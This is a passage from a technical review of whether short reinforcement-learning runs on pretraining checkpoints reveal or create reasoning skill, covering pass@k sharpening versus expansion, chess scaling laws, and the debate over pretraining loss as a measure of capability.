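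This tie depends on how many solutions the SFT models were trained on. The dataset has about 23 per problem, and when Bansal and colleagues used all of them, SFT followed by RL had the best pass@1. They argue that one solution per problem is more realistic because good solutions are expensive. That is reasonable for someone building a model, but the result with all the solutions still matters for evaluation, because it shows that direct RL doesn't necessarily bring out everything a checkpoint could quickly learn to do.

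Direct RL also barely changed scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. So a tester could probably use the same RL-trained copy to check other skills.

Some of the 16-point gain at 4 billion tokens may come from formatting rather than mathematical skill, because RL taught the trained models to answer in the right format every time. Formatting probably doesn't explain most of the gain, since in one unsuccessful run from this checkpoint the model learned the format and still hardly improved on GSM8K. Only the base checkpoints had demonstrations in their prompts, and Bansal and colleagues used eight, the number that gave the best scores, so the comparison isn't biased against the base checkpoints. Results varied a good deal between random seeds before 10 billion tokens, and the 18% comes from the best of four.

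Training until scores stopped improving also took several days on A100 and H100 chips. If each of the ten passes specified in the settings covered all of the roughly 80,000 problems in the GSM8K-like set, the run would have taken about 1,560 steps and 25 million rollouts. That is nearly five times as many rollouts as in the R1-Zero run, though they were much shorter and the model was far smaller. So the result shows that the 4-billion-token checkpoint could learn from its own attempts, but not that a short run would have been enough to reveal this.

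### Harder problems, more mathematics or a bigger model

On MATH, direct RL helped less. It raised scores by about 5 to 10 points over the base checkpoints but stayed below SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. This is roughly what the signal formula predicts, since a model that rarely solves competition problems gets few mixed groups from them. Training on written solutions avoids this problem by showing the model answers it would almost never sample.

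Bansal and colleagues then pretrained two new models from scratch. One kept the size at 1 billion parameters and added 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics. The other kept the original text and increased the size to 4 billion parameters. The larger model scored higher on MATH both before and after RL, but the gain from RL was no bigger. The extra mathematics made the gain substantially bigger, and direct RL now matched SFT alone. Adding the mathematics took about a fifth more pretraining compute, while the larger model took four times as much.

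However, the added text was similar to the test problems. It included about 1.1 billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems, some written as conversations and some as programs. Text like this could improve a model's mathematics, or it could mainly teach the model how solutions to such problems usually go. Either way, the model would sample more correct answers for RL to reinforce, so the experiment can't distinguish between these two effects.

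Another weakness of the comparison with model size is that Bansal and colleagues pretrained their 4-billion-parameter model on only 12.5 tokens per parameter, compared with 50 for the smaller one. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) varied size and data more widely, training over 100 models of 1 and 4 billion parameters on web text, then on mathematical text, then with SFT and RL. After RL, the larger model scored slightly lower than the smaller one on mathematics when both had seen 80 billion tokens of web text (15.7% against 18.0%), but much higher when they had seen 160 billion (27.8% against 17.5%). Bansal and colleagues may have stopped pretraining their larger model too early for its size to help.

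When Qi and colleagues left out the mathematical text, RL sometimes made results worse than SFT alone, and the benefit from RL tended to grow as they added more of that text. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result from varying how often a kind of context appeared in pretraining. RL failed to carry reasoning over to contexts that were almost absent, but succeeded once exposure passed about 1%. A little relevant text may be enough, at least in a controlled setting like this one.

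### A larger model that started later

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ran RL on public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. They used no SFT and stopped every run after 500 steps, so these were probe runs in the strict sense. The main task was 1,000 arithmetic word problems generated from templates, with 200 held out for testing. They also tried random rewards, but the results below come from runs that rewarded correct answers.

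After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the score by an average of 0.4 points. At the end of the main pretraining stage, after 3,896 billion tokens, the checkpoint scored close to zero (2.5%) when tested before RL. RL raised that score by an average of 79.5 points, with individual runs finishing between 61.5% and 90.5%.

Mao and colleagues also found two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% before RL, but whose best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. This is some of the most direct evidence that a short run can reveal a difference that prompting does not. However, the held-out problems could come from the same templates as the training problems, so the difference may lie partly in how quickly each checkpoint learned the templates. Also, a model that scores 2.5% on simple arithmetic after training on almost 4 trillion tokens is probably failing at more than arithmetic. Some of its gain presumably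 came from learning to answer within the 96-token limit.

RL also started to work at different points for different tasks. At 462 billion tokens, it brought the model to 97.5% on questions that required looking up and combining invented facts, but only to 8.5% on arithmetic. On programming problems, gains appeared only in mid-training. Guessing may explain part of the early success on the lookup task, since a random answer was right 25% of the time. At that rate, 90% of groups of eight answers would contain both right and wrong ones, giving RL a signal even if the model knew nothing. RL can therefore improve results on a multiple-choice task earlier than on a task with open answers because random guesses earn rewards more often.

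Bansal and colleagues saw gains at 4 billion tokens, while Mao and colleagues saw almost none at 34 billion. The most likely reason is the pretraining text. OLMo-2-7B spent its first 3,896 billion tokens on a broad mix, mostly web pages, and only then moved to a curated mix that included GSM8K's training set and problems in the same style. Bansal and colleagues used a similar curated mix from the beginning. Their reinforcement-learning runs were also longer and had far more training problems. No one has run both recipes on the same checkpoints, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters.

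Most models train mainly on web text for most of pretraining, and RL on mathematics will probably start to work on such a model much later than 4 billion tokens. After that, more pretraining seems to keep helping. Shen and colleagues found that checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster during RL and scored higher after it, both in chess experiments and with a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model, although they applied SFT before RL.

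### More rollouts or easier problems

If an early checkpoint rarely succeeds, the obvious remedy is to sample more rollouts per problem. Bansal and colleagues tested this with a single model, using hard problems to imitate an early checkpoint and easy ones to imitate a late checkpoint. They sampled 64 answers to each GSM8K-like problem and classed it as easy if at least 16 were correct and hard if at most 8 were. Then they ran RL on 10,000 easy and 10,000 hard problems, using either 5 or 64 rollouts per problem.

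The model reached similar final scores with 5 and 64 rollouts. It needed fewer training problems with 64, but much less compute with 5, especially early in training. The compute advantage was clearest in pass@8 on the hard set.

The signal formula helps to explain this. At a success rate of 5%, a group of 64 carries a signal 96% of the time and a group of 5 only 23% of the time. But 64 rollouts are enough for almost 13 groups of 5, and about three of those will carry a signal. When successes are rare, it is usually better to spread the same number of rollouts over more problems. Large groups make more sense when there are few suitable problems, or when a tester has fixed the number of steps and can use a lot of compute on each one.

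No group size helps if the success rate is effectively zero. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this case on a graph-search task. When the base model never produced a correct answer, they found that methods that reward partial progress, encourage varied attempts or work out which steps deserve credit all failed. Adding easier examples to the training set, without changing the algorithm, eventually enabled the model to solve the original hard task.

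This suggests that a training set for a series of checkpoints should include some problems that even the weakest checkpoint occasionally solves. The strongest checkpoint will learn very little from these problems, because nearly all of its rollouts will succeed. The set therefore has to cover a wide range of difficulty, and each checkpoint will in effect learn from a different part of it.

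## Does the run uncover skill that was already there, or create it?

On ordinary mathematics problems, a short run probably uncovers existing skill more than it creates new skill. Longer runs can teach a model to solve problems it almost never solved before, but the clearest examples come from artificial tasks, and researchers still disagree about how often this happens elsewhere.

The answer determines what a probe run measures. If RL only makes a checkpoint's existing solutions more frequent, the score after the run measures the checkpoint. If RL builds new skill, the score also depends on the training, and a different set of training problems might have built a different skill. In that case, a developer who saw a later checkpoint do better after RL couldn't tell whether pretraining had added the skill itself or only made the model quicker to learn it.

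Researchers usually study this question using pass@k. Sharpening means pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k doesn't, so the model succeeds more reliably on problems it could already solve. Expansion means pass@k at large k rises too. Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose the base model solves 60 of a benchmark's 100 problems on 30% of attempts, 10 on 2% of attempts, and the rest never, and RL raises the first rate to 70% but lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 then rises from 18.2% to 42%, while pass@256 falls from 69.9% to 60%. For this reason, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports the change in pass@256 alongside pass@1.

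### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for sharpening. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared base models with the versions that *SimpleRL-Zoo* had trained from them by direct RL. Both were given the same prompt, with no demonstrations. The RL-trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

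In Yue and colleagues' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Five other RL algorithms gave much the same result as GRPO. RL usually makes a model's output less varied, which could explain the drop, so they raised the sampling temperature of an RL-trained model until its output was as random as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still did better.

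Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the RL-trained model's answers were under the base model. These answers had low perplexity, like the answers the base model was most likely to write. They conclude that the reasoning was already in the base model. But they tested only two problems, and perplexity is an average over all the tokens in an answer. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it raises the perplexity by only about 0.7%, even though the base model would hardly ever write that solution.

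Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, counted the questions gained and lost after RL training instead of comparing averages. They drew thousands of answers to most questions, and up to 8,192 in mathematics. A question counts as gained if only the RL-trained model ever solves it, and as lost if only the starting model does. One RL-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 48 questions and lost 175, while it and its starting model both solved another 2,388.

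Some of these changes must be due to luck. If both models solve a question once in 8,192 tries on average, there is a 23% chance that it will look lost and the same chance that it will look gained. But luck of this kind produces about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain a ratio of more than three to one.

RL can greatly improve a model's first-attempt accuracy without expanding the set of problems it can solve. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, the same project's RL-trained model solved 96% on the first attempt, while its starting model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every puzzle.

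Wu and colleagues also compared RL with SFT from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same dataset. RL lost more questions than it gained on four of six benchmarks and had a net gain on the other two, while SFT had no net loss on any. On Minerva, RL scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but SFT scored higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%). Yue and colleagues saw a similar contrast when a base model learned from a stronger model's written solutions, which raised its whole pass@k curve.

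### Getting the gain without training

If RL only sharpens a model, we should be able to sharpen the model directly, without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaled, which made likely answers much more likely relative to the rest.

Sharpening the distribution over whole answers is different from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose opening A leads to one answer, with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to two answers, with probability 0.3 each. Sharpening only the first token raises the probability of B to 0.84, because B starts with 0.6 of the total. Sharpening whole answers raises the probability of A to 0.61, because its one answer is the most probable of the three.

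No one can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated the sharpened distribution. Their procedure generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and regenerates everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version, depending mainly on the probability the base model assigns to each. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. It uses no checker and changes no weights, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

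Without changing the model's weights, this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 49.6% with ordinary sampling to 74.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.5%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the method scored 57.3% and GRPO scored 53.7%, though the GRPO run had trained only on mathematics. Lowering the temperature was enough to bring the MATH500 score to 69.0%, so much of the apparent gain from RL came from comparing it with very random sampling.

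In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on harder problems. Direct RL raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, while sharpening the base model gave no consistent gain. On MATH-500, sharpening recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RL in three pairs of models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues already used a fairly low temperature for ordinary sampling, which explains part of their disagreement with Karan and Du. Sharpening also handled long answers poorly, and the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

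They then combined the two models. The base model wrote the text, except where its most probable next token differed from that of the RL-trained model. At those points, about 4% of the total, the RL-trained model supplied the token. The combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL. When the base model's own most probable token was used at the same points (after the same opening word), the score was only 14.7%. So the base model can write almost all of a good solution, but it also needs a few tokens from the RL-trained model, and taking its own most probable token at those points is not enough.

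Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model habitually did, by itself raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. Most of the later replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate a habit of checking, cut the score to 4.5%.

### Evidence for expansion

ProRL (2025), from NVIDIA, makes the best-known argument that reinforcement learning can create new skill. It trained a model with GRPO for much longer than usual and periodically reset the reference for the drift penalty so that the model could keep changing. ProRL argues that long training can enable a model to solve some problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling.

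The model that gained 48 questions and lost 175 came from ProRL, which shares four authors with *The Invisible Leash*. The later counts in *The Invisible Leash* support a weaker version of ProRL's claim. RL did expand what the model could solve on a few kinds of puzzle, where an earlier ProRL model outperformed its starting model at every sample size tested, and 39 of the 48 gained questions were outside mathematics. But overall, the losses were larger than the gains. The starting model had also been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the results are weak evidence about RL applied directly to a base model.

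Stronger evidence comes from experiments that controlled everything the model saw. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran RL on problems from several difficulty ranges. An attempt passed the final test only if every step and the answer were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

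On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. Those training problems were just beyond the pretraining range, and the base model still solved some of them when given 128 attempts. RL on much easier or much harder problems didn't reliably raise pass@128 on the longer problems.

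The same study found the threshold of about 1% for carrying skills over to a rare context, in this case a kind of story. Pretraining included that kind of story only in two-operation problems, but when these made up 1% of the data, RL could still teach the model to solve 20-operation problems of the same kind. In this experiment, 1% was about 100 million tokens. The experiment doesn't show whether a large model would need the same share or only a similar amount of text. In a pretraining run of 10 trillion tokens, 1% would be 100 billion tokens, or 1,000 times as much text as in the experiment.

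In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied what a model does when it goes beyond its base. They pretrained a small model on a made-up grammar, in which each rule replaces a short string with a single letter or the reverse. In RL, the model had to reduce a long string to one letter and was rewarded only for reaching the right one. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have exceeded the 256-token limit.

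On the two hardest levels, which had 16 problems each, the base model failed all 1,024 attempts at every problem. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that combined several rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model could turn "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts had not appeared as single steps in pretraining, and the model reused them on new problems.

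This is a good demonstration that RL can create a procedure, although the word limit may exaggerate the expansion. With a higher limit, the base model may have been able to solve the same problems slowly. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained an existing model, Qwen3-4B, to simplify logical circuits, though the starting model did produce the compressed solutions on rare occasions in 1,024 attempts.

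In the grammar experiment, RL first made the model better at applying single rules. Shortcuts began to spread only around iteration 5,000 and overtook single steps around iteration 12,500. A probe run of a few hundred iterations would therefore have measured almost only the original skill.

### Pass@32 under direct RL

Bansal and colleagues found that applying RL directly to early checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they applied SFT first, SFT raised pass@32 substantially, and the RL that followed lowered it slightly while continuing to raise pass@1. They conclude that direct RL expands what a model can do, and that sharpening appears only when SFT comes first.

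They attribute this to SFT, which had already shown the model solutions to the same questions and so left less for RL to discover. That is plausible, but 32 attempts are too few to show that RL expanded the set of problems the model can solve. Suppose RL raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 10%. The original model could already solve it at least once in 500 attempts more than 99% of the time, but because pass@32 rises from 28% to 97%, the ability looks new.

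The direct-RL experiment of Zhang and colleagues shows how misleading this can be:

| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After direct RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |

Stopping at k = 64 would have shown a clear expansion, but it was gone at k = 256. The models that Yue and colleagues tested in mathematics had also gone through direct RL, so SFT can't be the only cause of sharpening, though it could be one. Recent base models may also have seen so many worked solutions in pretraining that they resemble Bansal and colleagues' SFT models more than the early checkpoints in that study.

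### What happened to individual chess moves

Pass@k measures whether a model succeeds, but not what RL changed. Chess allows a closer look because each position has a limited number of legal moves and each puzzle has a known solution. Shen and colleagues studied small chess models, estimating the probability of every legal move before and after RL by averaging over 128 samples of the model's reasoning. They then sorted the changes by what happened to the correct move.

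On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. Two other changes were more common on hard puzzles. In some cases, a correct move with a probability below 5% rose into the top three. In others, the correct move stayed outside the top three while RL strengthened the wrong move the model already preferred. RL therefore made some solutions more likely and others less likely, which helps to explain why pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models even as pass@1 rose.

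Shen and colleagues also tested whether RL had simply raised all the probabilities to the same power, as in Karan and Du's method. RL had sharpened the probabilities on average, but the amount varied greatly between positions, and a single power fitted the data only moderately well.

A model can already make a move that has a probability of 4%, since the move would turn up at least once in 128 tries 99.5% of the time. But if a puzzle needs three correct moves in a row and each has a probability of 4%, the model will find the whole solution only about once in 15,600 attempts. RL could make this solution common by strengthening three moves the model could already make. Whether that counts as uncovering a skill or creating one depends on whether "skill" means the individual moves or the whole solution.

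The comparison is limited because it starts from the model after SFT, not the base model. Some of the rare correct moves may have been more probable before SFT.

### What RL can reach in theory

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove results about how the cost of RL depends on the base model. Policy gradients are the family of methods that includes GRPO. Suppose that the base model gives the correct response to a problem with probability α, and that the goal is to reduce the failure rate to ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a policy-gradient method needs this many checks of an answer:

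(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

Here γ measures how clearly the model's internal features separate the right next token from the wrong ones. For a target failure rate of 10%, a base success rate of 1 in 50 gives 60/γ², and a rate of 1 in 1,000 gives 1,010/γ². Nearly all of the second figure comes from how rarely the model succeeds at the start.

If the base model does no better than guessing, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the response. With 20 tokens to get right and 10 options for each, α is 1 in 10²⁰. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier, and prove that in the worst case, RL that checks only final answers may need exponentially many checks to go beyond what the base model can already produce. Checking after every token removes this exponential dependence on length, because the model can then find the right tokens one at a time. In the example, the number of checks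 would depend on 20 × 10 instead of 10²⁰.

This result goes further than the coverage theorem of Foster and colleagues, because it applies to the average error across many problems and to methods close to those in use. But it simplifies the network in a similar way, and it assumes that each problem has a single correct response, whereas real problems usually have many. Learning can also carry over between problems, as in the grammar experiment, where RL on the three easier levels led to solutions on the two hardest.

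Adding brief supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also help RL extend what a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models. They then alternated RL with brief SFT on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems that the model solved rarely or not at all. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models. The new approaches came from the teacher, so this isn't evidence that RL can invent them. It does show that a model that solves no new problems after ordinary RL may still be able to learn to, perhaps with very few examples to start from.

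### Does one success in a thousand count?

Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible token some probability above zero, so it could in principle write any text. In that strict sense, every solution is already in every base model. "Already there" therefore has to mean "likely enough to turn up in a realistic number of attempts", and researchers have to decide what number is realistic.

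Yue and colleagues regard 128 or 1,024 attempts as realistic. This is reasonable for predicting what RL can reinforce, since a training run can draw that many samples and use a checker to pick out the good ones. It is less reasonable for describing what the model can do for a user, who would get one correct answer among 999 wrong ones and might not be able to tell which was correct. RL that makes such a model succeed half the time makes a large practical difference, even if pass@1024 doesn't change.

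*Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, a measure with an explicit reliability threshold. It is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1 the weights are equal. At k = 128, 99.9% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.05, so the score barely measures reliability.

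Rare successes are also the ones most likely to be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would solve 23% of the problems with k = 256 attempts at each, 64% at k = 1,024 and 99.97% at k = 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of the AIME 2024 problems at k = 8,192, against 83.3% for a model trained with ProRL. The gap is only three problems out of 30, and random guessing would beat both models, so this comparison can't show that the starting model had more skill.

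Guessing probably helps base models more than RL-trained ones, because base models' wrong answers vary more. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts at an AIME problem, while the RL-trained model gave 8.0. A model that tries more different answers is more likely to hit the right one by chance, and this advantage is greatest at large k, where the curves cross.

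Still, luck can't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the successful attempts at problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and, leaving out one unclear case, 5 of 6 AIME problems. Base models' pass@k also caught up in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible, although those runs started from models that had already been fine-tuned. The controlled study with generated problems checked every step and still found no rise in pass@128 on familiar problems.

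### Which findings can hold together

Most of the conflicting findings can be reconciled. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* suggests that studies where RL uncovers existing skill and studies where it creates new skill have tested different kinds of task. Popular mathematics and programming benchmarks resemble much of the pretraining text, so the base model can already solve many of the problems occasionally, and RL makes it solve them more reliably. Made-up puzzles and grammars leave more room for RL to create new skill, as long as the base model has the component skills and sometimes succeeds. The length of the run also matters, since new procedures may take thousands of steps to develop.

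Uniform sharpening of the base model doesn't fully explain what RL does, because direct sharpening failed on AIME and fitted the chess data poorly. But direct RL can still involve sharpening, which appears in mathematics without any SFT once k is large enough.

A short probe run on familiar mathematics therefore mostly measures skill the checkpoint already had. Its shortness helps, because RL has little time to build anything new. This interpretation is less certain for tasks at the edge of what the checkpoint can do, where RL may combine a few rare steps into a solution that the checkpoint would almost never have produced on its own.

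## Could pretraining loss or repeated sampling tell us the same thing?

Pretraining loss and pass@k from repeated sampling can often rank checkpoints from a single pretraining run the same way a short RL run would. Lower loss and higher pass@k both tend to go with a better score after RL, and both take much less compute to measure. They are less reliable for predicting how much RL will change a particular model's score or which problems the model will learn to solve, so a short RL run is more likely to be worthwhile for those questions.

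Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. It is the average of −ln p over every token in the text, where p is the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92. Its perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, would be 2.5, as if it were choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

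Developers already track loss during pretraining, so using it takes almost no extra computing. RL takes a lot of computing even for tiny models. Shen and colleagues needed about 160 hours on an H200 chip to run 2,000 steps of RL on a chess model with only 50 million parameters.

### A scaling law from chess

Those chess models provide the best evidence that loss can predict the result of RL. Shen and colleagues took checkpoints of models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, gave each the same SFT, and ran RL on chess puzzles. They measured loss on human games the models had not seen, and tested the models on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, so that no model came close to solving them all.

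Over the range of compute that they could afford, each model's pass@1 rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute. They described each line by its height at a reference amount of compute and by its slope, and then fitted both to properties of the checkpoint:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute spent on RL. C_ref is the reference amount of RL compute, set at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The function f converts loss into a score at that reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

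Suppose one checkpoint has a height of 40% and a slope of 8 points, and a weaker one has a height of 30% and a slope of 5 points. At the reference compute they are 10 points apart. At a hundredth of that compute, the formula gives 24% and 20%, a gap of only 4 points. If better checkpoints also learn faster, a short run will show a smaller difference between them than a longer run would, so noise can hide the difference more easily.

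Shen and colleagues found that models with lower loss almost always scored higher after RL. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which has a magnitude of 1 when two rankings match perfectly. The magnitude was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations of RL compute and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Loss was less strongly correlated with the models' scores straight after SFT, before RL.

This last result suggests that a score after RL reflects the quality of pretraining better than a score before RL does, which is the reason for doing a probe run. But it also weakens the case for probe runs, because loss had already put the checkpoints in nearly the same order without any RL.

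The slope rose with the number of pretraining tokens (its correlation with the logarithm of the token count was 0.84). In a joint fit, the coefficient on tokens was about twice the coefficient on model size. The pattern did not hold on the easiest puzzles, where the strongest models had little room to improve and so had shallow slopes. Shen and colleagues also left out each run in turn and predicted it from the others. Their formula predicted the omitted runs well, provided that they gave it the measured loss.

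### How far the law reaches

They then repeated the analysis on a language model with one billion parameters. They pretrained it on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them mathematical web text, and took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They trained each checkpoint with SFT on written solutions and then with RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Again, lower loss predicted a higher score after RL, the relation became tighter with more RL compute, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

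This second test is easier to pass than it looks, because loss generally falls during a pretraining run, so ranking checkpoints by loss gives nearly the same order as ranking them by token count. The chess result is stronger because it covers four model sizes, and a small model trained for a long time can have the same loss as a larger one trained briefly.

The chess checkpoints also spanned up to a thousandfold range of pretraining compute. A correlation of 0.99 over that range doesn't show that loss can separate two checkpoints that are close together, which is the comparison a developer would make when deciding whether the last few weeks of pretraining helped.

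Both series also had SFT before RL. SFT was hard to avoid in chess because the pretraining data contained only moves and no reasoning. But SFT teaches every checkpoint the same answer format and the same way of laying out its reasoning. Differences in format and layout are a large part of why direct RL works so unevenly on different base models, so loss may well predict the results of direct RL less accurately than those of RL after SFT.

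### OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about loss

In late 2026, two leading AI companies argued publicly about how much we can learn about a model from its loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a measure developers could share, mainly to support common limits on frontier training. He thinks the methods developers apply after pretraining mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text.

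OpenAI also released the losses of 13 of its base models on its own code, which it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected that it doesn't depend on RL at all. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the post, gives these figures:

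| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored far above GPT-4o despite having almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to RL. GPT-4.5's loss was lower by more than a year's progress at the pace of the time, but it still scored below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 show a smaller effect of the same kind, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses.

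The longer trend also supports this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Progress across the industry sped up during part of that period. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change came around the time reasoning models appeared.

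Pachocki doesn't deny any of this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that advances outside pretraining are one of the four difficulties he lists.

### Why both can be right

Kaplan's figures are compatible with the chess law. The formula gives different scores to two models with the same size, tokens and loss if one has had more RL, because C is larger in the second term. Shen and colleagues also used the same SFT, RL algorithm and training problems for every chess checkpoint, whereas OpenAI's models differed in how much RL they received and probably in most of these other respects. Loss ranks checkpoints well within one recipe, but it can't predict how much a different recipe would add.

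But a probe run also keeps the recipe fixed. If OpenAI had given the base models behind GPT-4o and o3 the same short run, they might well have scored about the same, as their losses would suggest. So Kaplan's comparison is a good argument against judging finished models by loss, but it gives little reason to judge checkpoints by probe runs instead. Better evidence would be a pair of base models with the same loss that respond differently to the same RL.

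In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, the Llama model trained on text rich in checking and backtracking gained far more from RL than the one trained on the control text. Yet their average losses on general text were probably similar, because each was trained on only 8.3 million tokens of new text.

A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose one token in 100,000 begins a phrase like "let me try another way", and further training raises the probability the model gives that token from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The loss on that token falls by ln 100, or about 4.6, but the average loss falls by only 0.000046. At OpenAI's earlier pace, a drop that small takes less than a day. Yet the change could be decisive for RL, because the model would now try another way a hundred times as often.

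Loss can also make a capable model look bad. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, although it could be excellent at everything else. They suggest that auditors who suspect a developer of gaming the measure might need to train the model briefly to bring out what it can do. A probe run could provide that training.

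### Whose loss, on what text?

Comparing losses between companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. If two models give a passage the same overall probability, with a total loss of 22.5, a model that splits the passage into 25 tokens has an average loss of 0.90, while one that splits it into 30 has an average of 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the losses still wouldn't be comparable because each company tests on its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared dataset.

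None of this is a problem for checkpoints from one pretraining run, as long as the developer uses the same tokenizer and test text throughout. The choice of text still matters, because loss on code may not fall much when a developer adds competition mathematics to the training data, even if this makes RL on mathematics work far better.

A single average also doesn't show which skill has improved. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76. OpenAI could only discover that ability by testing the models. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but admits he doesn't know what they will be. A probe run does measure performance, though only on a narrow set of tasks.

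### Pass@k before and after RL

Repeated sampling also tests a specific skill, and it needs no training. A test with 64 attempts at each of 500 problems takes 32,000 attempts, about as many as Bansal and colleagues generated in two steps of RL, at 16,384 per step. Each attempt also takes less compute than in RL. By Shen and colleagues' accounting, generating an attempt and then training on it takes about five times as much compute as generating it alone.

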